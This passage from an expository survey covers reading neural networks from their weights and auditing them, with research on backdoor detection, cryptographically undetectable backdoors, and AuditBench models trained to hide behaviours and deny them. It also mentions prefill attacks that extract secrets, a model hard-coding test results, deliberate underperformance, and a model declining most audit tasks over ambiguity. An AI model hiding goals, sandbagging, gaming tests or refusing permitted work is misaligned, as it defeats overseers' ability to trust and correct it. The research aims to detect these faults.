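If v equals t, this sum is 0 − 0 + 1 = 1. If v is one larger than t, the sum is 0 − 2 + 2 = 0, and it is also 0 for every other whole number. The last layer adds the results of sixteen of these tests and subtracts 15, so its result is 1 only if all sixteen numbers match their targets. The targets can be read from the biases.

The thousands of layers before that were much harder. Alex first looked by hand for parts he could understand and found none. He then turned the network into a system of equations for a constraint solver, which ran without finishing. Next he merged the units that only passed a value along, which made up about 80 per cent of the units in roughly 1,500 layers. This cut the network from roughly 2 million nodes to 75,000, but the solver still didn't finish. He worked out the range of values each unit could take, switched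 to another type of solver, and got down to 20,000 variables, but was stuck again.

He got further by thinking about the people who had made the puzzle. The puzzle had to be solvable, yet brute force on the network evidently failed, so he suspected a function that is easy to compute and hard to reverse. The layer widths repeated in 32 identical blocks, and he learned from ChatGPT that common hash functions, which turn any text into a short, scrambled number, use 32 blocks of computation. Alex fed strings into the network, computed several standard hashes of the same strings, and compared them with the values in the second-to-last layer. One of the hashes, MD5, matched. The weights helped him decide where to look, but he identified the function by guessing at the authors' intentions and running the network.

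The comparison also revealed a bug that made the network's result differ from the real MD5 for inputs longer than 32 characters. Alex matched the neurons to the variables of the published algorithm and traced the fault to the first seven layers, which store the length of the input in the wrong form. A length of 384 bits should appear as the bytes 128, 1, 0, 0, since 128 + 1 × 256 = 384, but the network stored 384, 0, 0, 0. He wrote to Jane Street about the bug and learned that it wasn't intentional.

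He knew exactly what the network computed, but not which input solved the puzzle, because a hash is designed so that nobody can run it backwards. He had to guess inputs, and the puzzle's authors had left hints that the answer was two lower-case English words. A list of the 10,000 most common words was too short. With a longer list he found the answer, "bitter lesson", which is the title of an essay on AI research by Rich Sutton.

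Alex's methods depended on features that training doesn't produce. Because the network used whole numbers, he could safely merge units and bound their values exactly, and its repeated blocks suggested a known algorithm. Once he had identified the algorithm, he could check the network against it neuron by neuron. But a network that has learned to recognise cats has no published algorithm to check it against.

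### Language models as readers of weights

In a blog post of 2 November 2026, Rikiya Takehi and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's language model, could work directly with the weights of other networks. They gave the model a network's weights as rows of numbers and asked in plain English what the network had been trained to do. They use the term "weight-space programming" for this kind of work, which also includes repairing networks and writing new ones.

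*Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) reports that Astra named the game for all four game-playing networks it saw, and the shape that each of three small image generators drew. It also identified the training language of three small text models, although the researchers had removed the layers that deal with individual characters. In four attempts from the weights alone, it failed to tell which of two language models was sycophantic (agreed with whatever the user suggested). Most of these tests had one to four attempts and no control for lucky guesses.

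The networks were also thousands of times smaller than Astra, according to the Hindustan Times article *AI models can tinker with one another's brains*. Fazl Barez of Oxford University, whose survey appears earlier, told the newspaper that Astra's abilities probably emerged only because it had been trained on earlier experiments in which people did the same thing.

Within days, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) at the Alan Turing Institute in London tried to repeat the work. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, they gave the original four game networks to Astra and to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, three times each. Each model named the right game in all 12 attempts. When the team shuffled the numbers within each weight matrix, both did no better than chance. Shuffling, unlike reordering the hidden units, destroys the function a network computes, so the models were identifying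 the games from the weights rather than guessing which games researchers tend to use.

Most of the information came from the input layer. Every game took place on a 10 × 10 grid, and the prompt listed the inputs for the player, moving objects, rewards and obstacles. Training changes an input's outgoing weights only if the input is sometimes active. A cell that no object ever enters keeps its small starting weights, so the size of the first-layer weights roughly maps where objects appeared during training. In a heatmap of these sizes, a person can see the paddle along the bottom row in Breakout or the corridors in Pac-Man.

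To test whether Astra could recover more than the map, Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three more games, two of which they designed. Astra recovered the layout every time. One early network for Whac-A-Mole, in which the player hits moles as they pop up from holes, used only six of the nine holes, and Astra found exactly those six. But it mostly failed to work out how the games worked. In Whac-A-Mole, the player hits a mole by choosing "do nothing" while standing on it, and Astra identified this as the action to avoid. In another game, the player was a falling asteroid that had to dodge shots from a spaceship. Astra described the movement almost perfectly, but it labelled the game Frogger in all three runs and never identified the ship as the source of the shots.

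The one exception was in the third game, where the player never left the middle row but the network had strong weights for "up" and "down". In one run of three, Astra reasoned that these actions must do something other than move the player, and correctly inferred that they fired shots. It had deduced a rule of the game, although one success in three is hardly enough to rely on.

### Where the names come from

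Kundu's replication removed the spatial layout from the inputs. It used Claude Opus 5.5 and four Atari networks whose inputs were the 128 bytes of the console's memory. Claude still named the right game in 14 of 20 attempts. It got Pong and Freeway right every time and Breakout four times out of five, but never got Ms. Pac-Man right.

Claude's answers show how it identified the games. For Pong and Breakout, it found the important bytes by their unusually large weights, and Kundu confirmed that these were the right ones. Claude then named each game from memory, by recalling published lists of what those bytes hold. For example, it recalled that byte 99 in Breakout holds the ball's horizontal position. For Ms. Pac-Man, Claude also found the important bytes but didn't remember a list that matched them.

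In a second experiment, Kundu trained networks on four simple control tasks and padded them all to the same number of inputs and outputs so that their shape wouldn't reveal the task. But the padded shape accidentally matched that of LunarLander, one of the four tasks, in which the player lands a spacecraft. Claude answered "LunarLander" in 26 of 28 attempts. Kundu tried another shape, which happened to match a different benchmark, and Claude named that benchmark in 21 of 28 attempts. The other seven answers were all correct, and in each Claude had mentioned the padding or unused inputs. In one case, it reasoned that a padded input receives no training signal, so the weights leading from it should look unchanged by training. It counted six inputs that were in use and identified the task from that number.

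Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, looked at the same tendency in small image classifiers with about 125,000 weights, again using Claude Opus 5.5. Most conditions had a single run. Claude recognised networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, but it also answered "CIFAR-10" for all three networks trained on pictures of fast food. It mistook a network that classified satellite images with 99.57 per cent accuracy for an animal classifier. It labelled that network's output for trees "frog" because a feature for dark green increased that output.

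In the most informative test, Ahmed renumbered the outputs of a CIFAR-10 network without changing its accuracy. The standard order puts the vehicles at positions 0, 1, 8 and 9, and Ahmed moved them to 2, 4, 5 and 7. Claude correctly grouped outputs 2, 4, 5 and 7 together, so it was reading the weights. But it named them by the standard order and mistook the automobile and the truck for a deer and a horse. Its interpretations of nine pairs of classes were all wrong.

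The delivery network had the same gap, since its weights couldn't reveal what x1 and x2 stood for. A human analyst faces this gap too, but a language model guesses the most familiar possibility, sometimes very confidently. For example, it gave 70 per cent for the animals in the satellite network.

Claude did better on questions about the training run that could be answered from the network's stored numbers. Ahmed stopped training some networks after three steps, and Claude worked out how many steps they had taken. Many image networks keep a running average of how much each activation varies. In common software this average starts at 1 and keeps nine-tenths of its value at each step, so after three steps it is near 0.9³ = 0.729 if the activations vary little. Kundu's tests included ten untrained networks, and Claude recognised all of them, often from the exact range of their starting values.

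### Circuits and compiled programs

With text models, too, Claude could identify a mechanism from the weights but not the subject matter. Kundu trained three models, one each on Python code, English, and Japanese in Roman letters, and removed the layers that connect to individual characters. Claude could use Python to do calculations on the remaining weights but wasn't allowed to run the network. It was asked to find the heads that continue a repeated pattern by copying what followed last time. It multiplied weight matrices from successive layers, a known technique that the prompt didn't mention, and its answer included the right head in all 15 runs. When asked for the training language, it answered "English" in all 15 runs, which was right for only one of the three models.

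Claude also succeeded on sycophancy, where Astra had failed. Kundu fine-tuned three pairs of small language models. In each pair, one model answered honestly and the other repeated the user's suggestion. Using the weights, Claude picked the sycophantic model in all six attempts. But the two attempts on each pair found the same thing, so they amount to only three guesses, which would all be right by chance one time in eight. Claude also had the model's vocabulary, which let it check how strongly each attention head copied the labels of multiple-choice answers. The heads it named as responsible didn't pass Kundu's test, which measured attention to the user's suggestion. When Claude could look at attention patterns from actual runs, all the heads it named passed.

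Marasini and colleagues measured such skills more broadly, with ten tasks that required reading the network without running it. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score was 0.744 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 0.928 for GPT-6.1-sol. In another group of tasks, the goal was to determine whether a network had never had an ability or had a blocked one that a small edit could restore. This distinction matters when checking a model for dangerous skills. The three Claude models scored between 0.49 and 0.50, about as well as guessing, and GPT-6.1-sol scored 0.26. All these scores are lower bounds, because Marasini and colleagues gave zero to runs that their monitoring had flagged for possible cheating and nobody had yet reviewed.

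The most complete reading so far is of a network that the language model Astra wrote, without any training, to play Breakout. Goworek and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5.5 and Astra to translate the network's 20,486 weights back into Python. The models were allowed to do calculations on the weights but not to run the network. The two translations chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states that the team tested. Both programs also describe the same mechanism, which doesn't depend on the bricks. One pair of units registers the ball's direction, four others work out where it will come down, and the next layer steers the paddle to that spot.

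An explanation this good was possible because the network was a program to begin with. Astra set only 815 of the weights to nonzero values, many of them in the hundreds, which makes the units act as on-off switches. A network trained on the same game uses nearly all its weights, and their typical size is 0.08. Astra's network, like Jane Street's, is easy to decompile for reasons that don't apply to a trained one.

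Some tasks also have no program to find. When Goworek and colleagues asked Astra to write a network that recognises handwritten digits, the results were right about 50 per cent of the time. Comparing each image with the average picture of each digit gives 82 per cent accuracy, and training a network of the same shape gives 97 per cent. This fits Lillicrap and Kording's suspicion that recognising things depends on too much detail for a short set of rules to contain.

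### Looking for something hidden

An analyst often wants to know only whether a network contains something harmful. Goworek and colleagues trained pairs of language models with 190 million weights. In each pair, one model was clean and the other was poisoned to write gibberish whenever a certain keyword appeared. They told Astra that one model was poisoned and let it read the weights as text, but not run any code.

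When the poison was mixed in throughout training, Astra picked the right model in 10 of 10 runs. It noticed that a few rare tokens, the units of text that a model reads, had trained weights in one model but still had their starting weights in the other. Astra took these tokens for the trigger, but they were more likely traces of the gibberish, which the team had drawn from the whole vocabulary. When the poison came in a short round of extra training at the end, Astra was right in 7 of 10 runs. Random guessing would do at least that well about 17 per cent of the time. Astra did not find the keyword in any run.

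The team also tested adapters, small sets of extra weights that change a model's behaviour. Astra distinguished adapters that made a model lie or run scams from harmless ones in 23 of 32 cases, a result that would happen by luck about once in a hundred tries. But when the bad behaviour appeared only after a keyword, Astra did no better than chance, and none of its 64 attempts identified either the keyword or the behaviour. In all these tests Astra had a harmless version to compare with and knew that the other was bad, advantages that an outside analyst with a single file usually lacks.

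Better readers of the weights might learn more, but there is a theoretical limit. Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that whoever trains a network can, in certain cases, hide a backdoor that no efficient method can detect. A backdoor is a secret way of changing an input slightly so that the network gives the answer the attacker wants. For example, a bank's loan network might approve anyone who knows how to adjust a few digits in the application.

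One of their results is about black-box access and applies to any network. The attacker adds a component that checks whether the input contains a valid digital signature, a code that proves who sent a message, and changes the output if it does. Only the holder of a secret key can produce such a signature, so an analyst who sends queries will practically never find one. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist. Somebody with the weights might well see the checking component, much as Alex saw the equality test at the end of Jane Street's network, but they still couldn't produce an input that triggers it. Alex could do so only because the answer was two English words.

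The other result holds even if the analyst has all the weights and the training data, but only for particular kinds of network. The main one has a first layer of random weights, which stay as they are, and a trained output layer on top. Each unit in the first layer computes a cosine. The attacker draws the random weights so that adding one secret pattern to any input shifts every cosine by about half a turn. Since

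cos(a + π) = −cos(a),

this flips the sign of every unit and so reverses the network's decision. The weights look like ordinary random numbers. Telling them apart from honest ones would mean solving a problem called continuous learning with errors, which the proof assumes to be infeasible. That problem is related to questions about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions, on which some newer encryption also relies.

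Both results still hold mathematically in late 2026, but each depends on an assumption that nobody has proved. The assumption about signatures is safer, because breaking one or several signature schemes would not undermine the result as long as some secure scheme remained. The result for full access depends on one specific problem being hard, and a fast method for solving it would remove the guarantee for that construction.

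Neither proof covers an analyst with full access to the weights of a large language model trained from end to end. Astra's failure with the keyword adapters involved ordinary backdoors, which used no cryptography and which nobody had tried to make undetectable. But if the assumption behind the full-access result holds, no analyst with a realistic amount of computing time, however skilled, can count on certifying any given network as clean by examining it. With the random first layer, even the training data would not help, because the attacker tampers only with the random numbers used in training. An analyst who could repeat the training with random numbers from a trusted source would get a network without the backdoor, but would need the training procedure as well as the data.

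## Whether seeing inside beats asking questions

White-box access includes black-box access, so it reveals at least as much, but people disagree about how much more it reveals in practice. The answer affects what an outside analyst should ask for, because a company that sells predictions may refuse to share the model that makes them.

### Rule extraction in the 1990s

An early form of the disagreement concerned rule extraction, the conversion of a trained network into if-then rules. The first method appeared in 1988 and many more followed in the 1990s, according to *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023). Decompositional methods examine the network's internals, derive rules for each hidden and output unit, and combine these into rules that link inputs to outputs. Pedagogical methods only query the network and look for rules that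 reproduce its answers. Researchers score both on fidelity, the share of cases in which the rules and the network agree.

The template method that recovered "at least four of these five" from sixteen weights is decompositional, meaning that it writes rules for single units, and it works well when each unit stands for something. Thrun objected in *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations* that single units in ordinary trained networks typically don't represent anything so clear, which makes rules about them hard to write. Thrun still used the weights, but to prove rules about the whole network.

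The proofs use ranges instead of single numbers. In the delivery network, suppose x1 is between 6 and 8 and x2 is between 1 and 3. Then x1 − x2 is between 3 and 7, so h1 is too, while h2 is 0. The output is therefore between 3 and 7 for every pair in those ranges. No finite number of queries could prove this without an assumption about how the network behaves between the tested points. Thrun's networks had S-shaped units, so a program had to pass the ranges forwards and backwards through the layers, tightening them step by step. It accepted a rule if assuming the opposite answer led to a contradiction.

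Thrun tried this on a small network that modelled a robot arm with five joints, to find out which joint angles would drive the arm into the table. One proven rule was that the arm is safe if the second joint is at most 90.5 degrees and the third at most 27.3, whatever the angles of the other three. This alone covers 17.1 per cent of all configurations. About 11 rules covered half of them, but 10,000 rules covered only 84.4 per cent, because the boundary between safe and unsafe is curved and each rule describes a box. Thrun doubted that anyone would find a way to turn arbitrary networks into compact and accurate rules.

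### The argument for white-box access

Casper and colleagues make the modern case for opening the network. Their argument rests on several premises, and some are much safer than others.

The argument for looking inside a network starts from the number of possible inputs, which is far too large to test. A query can reveal a failure, but without further assumptions no finite set of queries can show that there are none. The rival delivery network showed this limit. How much it matters depends on how many inputs a network has and how abruptly its output can change between tested inputs.

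The results of querying a model depend on which queries the testers think of. A developer who knows the tests can also train a model to pass them without fixing the underlying flaw. Asking the model to explain its answers doesn't solve these problems, because language models often give explanations that don't match how they reached their answers.

Casper and colleagues also argue that access to the internals makes the search for failures more efficient. With the weights, an analyst can calculate how a small change in each input would affect the output. Without them, the analyst has to estimate these effects by querying the model. For a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, changing one value at a time would take about 150,000 queries for each step of the search. There are quicker methods, but they still give only estimates.

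The most ambitious premise is that a network's internals can provide evidence that a failure is absent. Suppose an auditor worries that a language model tells conservatives and liberals what they want to hear. If a classifier can't identify the user's stated politics from the model's activations, the model is very unlikely to be adjusting its answers to match them. This inference holds only if the classifier would have found the information wherever it was encoded. The reassuring result should also be rare, because a capable language model will nearly always encode what the user has just said. Finding the information is only weak evidence that the model adjusts its answers, because the model may never use it.

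Casper and colleagues conclude that rigorous audits need more than black-box access. For guarantees, that follows. For finding ordinary flaws, it depends on whether the analyst's tools get information out of the internals that queries would have missed. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, derive a limit on how much the internals can add:

gain in accuracy ≤ √(½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X))

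The task is to predict the model's answer Y to a new input X. D is the set of answers the analyst has already collected, V is the model's explanation of its own reasoning, and W is the output of the internal tool. I measures how much information W gives about Y beyond what X, D and V give. For W to improve predictions by five percentage points, I must be at least 0.005 nats, since √(½ × 0.005) = 0.05. W usually adds less as the analyst collects more answers. If those answers already determine Y, then I is zero and W can't improve the predictions, even if it shows a great deal about the mechanism.

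### Clinical networks with known answers

Reports that language models could name the game a network plays from its weights did not separate the effect of seeing the weights from the effect of being able to calculate with them. Liu and Yang (2026) separated the two in *Computation, not weight access*. They simulated patients with a type of brain haemorrhage and trained networks of 105 to 38,401 weights to predict death within a month. Most of the networks had ten clinical inputs and ten invented laboratory values, about which there is no medical knowledge. In some networks they planted a relationship, such as risk starting to rise when one laboratory value passes 6, or rising only if two values are both high. The other networks had no planted relationship.

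They then asked GPT-6 Astra to write a simpler formula that imitates each network. They counted a planted relationship as recovered if the formula contained it with the right sign and at least half the strength it had in the network.

When Astra had the weights as text and no tools, it recovered the relationship in all 12 runs on networks with 353 weights. At 3,457 weights, it found the threshold in all three runs, though with widely varying strength, and the two-value relationship in only one. Astra wrote that it couldn't carry out its planned calculations. It had worked out the correct slopes for one average patient, but extended them in straight lines to everyone else even though the networks weren't linear.

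Liu and Yang then gave Astra a tool that ran its code. In one version the tool held the weights, and in the other it returned only the network's predictions. Astra now recovered the planted relationship in all 39 runs, 27 with the weights and 12 with queries alone, on networks of up to 38,401 weights. It raised no false alarms in 21 runs on networks with nothing planted. On networks where Astra used both versions, its formulas were equally accurate with either one.

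The planted threshold shows why queries were enough. These networks add up risk on a scale called log-odds, and the threshold adds 0.9 × max(0, l − 6), where l is the laboratory value. If an analyst holds the other inputs fixed and asks for predictions at l = 1, 5 and 9, the threshold contributes 0, 0 and 2.7. Three queries reveal the bend, and a program can make thousands in moments. With only twenty inputs and a smooth function, a strong relationship is unlikely to go undetected.

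Liu and Yang also trained a network on records that missed many deaths among women farmers over 65, as might happen when families take dying patients home. The network's predictions for this group were 1.6 too low in log-odds, which made the predicted odds of death about a fifth of what they should have been. With the calculator, Astra found the group in all six runs, using only queries in three of them, and correctly put the age limit at 65. A script that tried combinations of conditions, also by queries, found the group in under a second but put the limit at 70. The script had an advantage because Liu and Yang knew what kind of group it had to find when they wrote it.

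The wording of the instructions mattered more than access to the weights. With a one-sentence instruction and no tools, Astra declined 17 of 21 audit and repair tasks, often because the request left something undefined. When a longer instruction told it to make a sensible choice and continue, it declined none of 24.

Repair was the only task that needed the weights, since the analyst has to change them, and Astra was worst at it. Liu and Yang asked Astra to raise the women farmers' log-odds by 1.6 and leave other patients' unchanged. With the calculator, Astra raised the women farmers' log-odds by almost 1.5 but also changed other patients' by about 0.2 on average. A short script did slightly better on both counts.

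### A blinded test with real patients

In a follow-up, *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) used real patient records, which are less tidy than simulated ones. The records came from the International Stroke Trial, which enrolled 19,435 patients in the 1990s. Liu and Yang trained eight models of four kinds, including neural networks, and made 24 copies with one planted flaw each. Some copies underestimated the risk of a group of patients, some treated a known risk factor as protective, and some had a sudden jump in risk at an arbitrary cut-off. Astra audited all 32 models three times using only queries, without knowing which were flawed.

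Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. All three misses were on the model with the weakest reversed risk factor. The three runs on each model always agreed, so the result amounts to 23 flaws out of 24. A script that Liu and Yang designed for these three kinds of flaw found all 24. Astra's prompt also named the three kinds, so the test doesn't show that Astra would have noticed a flaw of some other kind.

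Astra also reported many other problems. Of the 1,089 reports that a program could check, 60 per cent failed the check that Liu and Yang had fixed in advance. They had expected at most 10 per cent to fail. Most of the 655 failed reports had some basis in the model, since 412 described something it did on average, but too weakly to pass, and another 79 held for at least 5 per cent of patients. The program could not find the other 164, or 15 per cent of the checkable reports, in the model at all. Astra listed problems in 21 of 24 runs on models with no planted flaw, so a hospital could not treat a report from it as a sign that something was wrong. When Astra did find a planted flaw, however, it listed that flaw first in 68 of 69 runs, and a program can check every item on the list with more queries.

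Again, seeing the weights made almost no difference. For the two unflawed neural networks, Astra's formulas accounted for 95.1 per cent of the variation in the predictions when it had the weights and 94.7 per cent when it had only queries. The formulas were faithful, but across all the models they had a median of 128 terms, too many for a doctor to take in at a glance.

They also described the models rather than the patients. Astra listed 601 unexpected relationships in the unflawed models, but only 11 per cent held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6 per cent for random pairs of inputs. Much of what a flexible model learns beyond the well-known risk factors is noise, so an accurate description of the model includes that noise.

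### Language models with something to hide

A language model accepts text of almost any content and length, so nobody can test it by varying twenty numbers. If white-box access is more useful than questioning anywhere, it should be here. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 56 language models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to admit it. One behaviour was a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another was giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. An automated investigator, built on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

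The investigator succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs with chat alone and in 58.0 per cent with the best tool, a black-box one. A second language model wrote many different text openings, and the target continued them as plain text, outside the usual chat format. This worked best on models that had learned their behaviour from documents, probably because continuing text resembled their training.

White-box tools gave small and uneven gains. On the models that were easiest to audit, five such tools raised success from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on average. On a second group, success stayed at about 34 per cent. On models trained more thoroughly not to confess, the white-box tools did slightly worse than chat alone.

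Two cases help explain the averages. One set of models was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. By chatting with one of these models, the investigator found this in 1 of 16 runs. A sparse autoencoder raised that to 8 of 16 by showing features related to AI governance and criticism of government, which prompted the right questions, but two black-box tools reached 15 of 16 on the same model. Another model cheated on impossible coding problems by writing in the expected test results. The autoencoder gave an excellent clue, features for the formats used in programming contests, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the behaviour. A better investigator might get more out of the same tools.

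Planted behaviours may also make asking questions look more effective than it is. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports that, among models with planted biases, black-box auditing was more successful on those that stated their own bias more often (a correlation of 0.79). Asking would work less well on a model that can't or won't describe its fault.

To test this, Zhong and colleagues trained 720 small language models to answer yes or no according to a hidden rule, such as when to buy a car, based on between one and four of ten listed facts. They taught some models to explain their rule truthfully, some to explain a false rule, and some no explanation. They gave another language model ten of the answers and had it predict the rest.

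When the model's explanations were true, asking for them worked at least as well as any internal tool. When they were missing or false, tools that calculate how strongly each fact affects the answer improved accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders and several other tools gave no reliable improvement. Zhong and colleagues think most of these tools mainly pick up which facts are present, not which ones decide the answer. Casper and colleagues were therefore right that a model's explanations can fail the analyst and that examining its internals can then help. But the improvement was modest, even though the rules were simple and the analyst had only ten answers to work with.

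Behaviour that nobody planted should be a fairer test. When the language model Gemma-3-27B explained a program containing a function called randomNum(max, min), it misstated the range of the results in 26 of 30 answers. With the parameters renamed a and b, it made the mistake in 1 of 30. It had evidently relied on the names instead of following the arithmetic. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected thousands of such cases automatically and asked a language model to predict which edits to a prompt would change a behaviour, with and without three tools for reading the target model's activations.

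None of the tools improved the predictions. One of them, Anthropic's natural language autoencoder, produced written descriptions that usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour. But among the edits that changed the behaviour, the descriptions stated that one caused the other in only 0.6 per cent of cases, so the predictor had to guess at causes from what appeared together.

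Karvonen and colleagues allowed the tools only to read activations, so the result isn't evidence against ablation or patching. They excluded tools that intervene because an intervention could come close to running the experiment whose outcome the predictor was supposed to predict. For the same reason, the predictor couldn't edit the prompt and ask again, with or without the tools. Outside such a test, anyone with query access could run the experiment instead of predicting its outcome.

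### Where looking inside helped

Tools that read a model's internals are more useful when an analyst can't question the model freely. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to act on a secret and deny knowing it. One gave advice suited to a woman but claimed not to know the user's gender. A small auditor model had to guess the secret from a single ordinary exchange. In most settings, it did significantly better when it also received words or features read from the activations of the model with the secret. In nearly all cases, readings from the original model, which had no secret, gave no such benefit, so the tools were detecting the secret itself.

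When the target refused a direct request for the secret, internal tools still helped in two of the three settings, but a black-box method did much better in both. The auditor wrote the first words of the target's answer, such as "My secret is:", and the target's completion revealed the secret more than 90 per cent of the time. This counts as black-box because it involves only text, but an ordinary chat window doesn't let users write the start of the model's answer.

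In the third setting, a word-guessing game, nearly every method failed on direct questions. The model could refuse to answer without representing the secret word internally, which left little to read in the activations. An earlier draft had reported much better white-box results for this game. Cywiński and colleagues traced those results to their training data, which contained little besides the secret and so made its signal in the activations unrealistically strong. The white-box advantage disappeared once they mixed in ordinary conversations.

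Bias audits are a better case for looking inside the model. The usual black-box test changes "male" to "female" in a loan application, for example, and compares the answers. This can miss a model that responds to subtler signs of gender. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (Cyberey, Ji and Evans, 2026) instead leaves the gender unstated and changes how the model represents it. The method compares activations on texts with masculine and feminine associations to find a direction v that represents gender. It then removes the application's own contribution along v and adds λv, where λ runs from −1 for masculine to 1 for feminine. If the answer changes steadily with λ, the model's decision depends on gender.

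The researchers tried this with Llama-3.1-8B, using it to judge credit risk. Changing the stated gender altered the predicted chance of "bad credit" by 0.69 percentage points, whereas steering gave a slope of 5.11 points per unit of λ. Both methods showed a higher predicted risk for men. The two numbers aren't strictly comparable, because the slope depends on how the researchers scale v. Steering can also put a network into a state that no real application would produce, as careless patching did in the delivery network.

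So they ran a better black-box test, putting first names into the applications and using American birth records to determine how strongly each name indicates gender. The gap was 4.26 points with the most clearly male and female names, and about half a point when they included nearly all the ambiguous names too. The steering result had therefore pointed to a real bias that the obvious query missed, although queries could also find it once somebody thought of using names.

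Their most striking result is less certain. Saul-7B, a model trained on legal texts, had to decide whether to convict defendants based on a sentence they had spoken. Changing the sentence's dialect produced a gap of about 3 points, while steering towards the model's representation of Black speakers produced one of nearly 20. But a steering vector from a different dataset gave less than 5, and stating the defendant's race outright shifted convictions by almost 15 points in the other direction. The 20-point gap is a reason to investigate further, but it isn't yet a measurement of bias without a follow-up like the one with names.

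It therefore seems sensible to use both methods. Examining the internals can turn up a question nobody had thought to ask, as the autoencoder did with AI regulation and steering did with credit, and queries can then test whether the suspicion is right.

### What queries leave open

An analyst can determine what a network with a few dozen inputs and a fairly smooth output computes by querying it, provided they can make enough queries and have some idea of what to look for. Liu and Yang point out that a vendor wouldn't have to disclose its weights for an audit done this way.

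Queries can't settle how a network computes its output, because different mechanisms can give identical answers. The rival delivery network agreed with the original only on pairs without negative numbers, but two more units fix that:

2·max(0, x1 − x2) − max(0, x1) + max(0, x2) + max(0, −x1) − max(0, −x2)

The new version equals |x1 − x2| for every pair, so no query can distinguish it from the original. But the two can behave differently once someone edits them. Both contain a unit that computes max(0, x1 − x2). If an engineer deletes that unit from the original to stop penalizing early deliveries, the output for (7, 4) becomes 0, as intended. The same edit to the new version gives −3, which pays the supplier a bonus. Anyone repairing a network therefore needs to know which mechanism it uses.

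Asking questions can also miss rare behaviour. If 10,000 random queries produce no failure, an analyst can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. A service that answers a million requests a day could still fail 300 times a day. This estimate holds only if the queries are a fair sample of real use, and it is little help in ruling out a behaviour that depends on one particular phrase. Sheshadri and colleagues cite an earlier exercise in which black-box access wasn't enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

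White-box access doesn't close this gap for large models, as Astra's failure with the keyword adapters showed. A proof like Thrun's can rule out a failure over a whole range of inputs, but Thrun's networks had only a handful of units, and even then the rules didn't cover the full range. None of the white-box tools in these audits provided a comparable guarantee for a language model, where it would be far more useful.

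## Working out a network built for another purpose: four cases

An analyst who wants to know how a network computes its output needs its weights, which can be downloaded for many networks. It is harder to make a network built for another purpose work with the analyst's tools, and to find inputs that bring out the behaviour being studied. The chess network Leela is a good example because several outside groups have studied it in turn.

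### Does a chess network look ahead?

Leela Chess Zero is an openly available chess engine that combines a neural network with a search program. The search program tries sequences of moves, and the network guides it with a probability for every legal move and a forecast of the result. This design comes from AlphaZero, which its own makers have studied. The network also plays well without the search. A bot that used only the network's move probabilities reached ratings above 2600 on the chess site Lichess, which is below the best humans but far above most amateurs.

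Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, asked whether the network works out what will happen a few moves later, as human players do, or relies only on patterns in the current position. One such pattern is that a knight attacking two pieces at once is usually good.

The researchers first had to choose among many published versions of Leela. They took T82-768x15x24h, the strongest officially supported version when they began, which has 15 layers, 24 attention heads per layer and 109 million weights. It is a transformer, whereas many other Leela networks use an older design from image recognition. It treats the 64 squares of the board as a language model treats the words of a text, so each square has its own activations in every layer. At the end, the network scores a move using only the activations on the square the piece leaves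 and the square it lands on. This suggested that the network might also store information about future moves on the squares of those moves.

Leela's developers distribute the network in ONNX, a file format for exchanging trained networks, but the team's tools needed PyTorch, the software most researchers use. A conversion program produced PyTorch code for the network, and the team edited this code by hand so that they could read and change activations.

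Two features that the developers had added to improve Leela's play complicated the analysis. One is a component called smolgen, which is unique to Leela. In an ordinary transformer, an attention head computes a score from the activations at two positions, and this score determines how much information moves between them. Smolgen adds a second score, which a small extra network computes from the activations on the whole board. This makes it much harder to explain why a head attends to one square and not another. Jenner and colleagues did not try to explain this and studied only which squares the heads attended to.

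The other feature was Leela's use of past positions. The network takes in the current board position and the seven before it. The planned experiments needed slightly altered boards, and it was hard to invent believable histories for them. The team tried filling the history with zeros, repeating the current board, and making up a legal sequence. In most cases the output hardly changed, but in some it changed a lot, and they couldn't tell why. So they fine-tuned the network to behave the same with or without a history, and then left the history out.

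The fine-tuned network was as strong as the original on puzzles and in games between the two. Some attention heads that the team had already examined also seemed to work as before. As with the sparser delivery network, findings about the fine-tuned network are only a hypothesis about the original, but here the hypothesis is well supported.

### Puzzles that a weaker network can't solve

Next, the team needed positions in which looking ahead would matter. They started with 900,000 puzzles from Lichess, each with a single winning move and a known best continuation for both sides. They used a second Leela network with only 390,000 weights as a filter, and discarded a puzzle if any of these conditions held:

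- The weak network gave more than 10 per cent probability to any of the winning side's moves, since simple patterns might then be enough.
- The full network gave less than 50 per cent to any of those moves, since nobody would know which continuation to look for inside a network that had chosen a different one.
- The weak network gave less than 50 per cent to the opponent's first reply, since the continuation would then be hard to predict.

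About 22,500 puzzles remained, or 2.5 per cent. In 83 per cent of these, compared with 47 per cent of the original collection, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, usually because the opponent captured a sacrificed piece.

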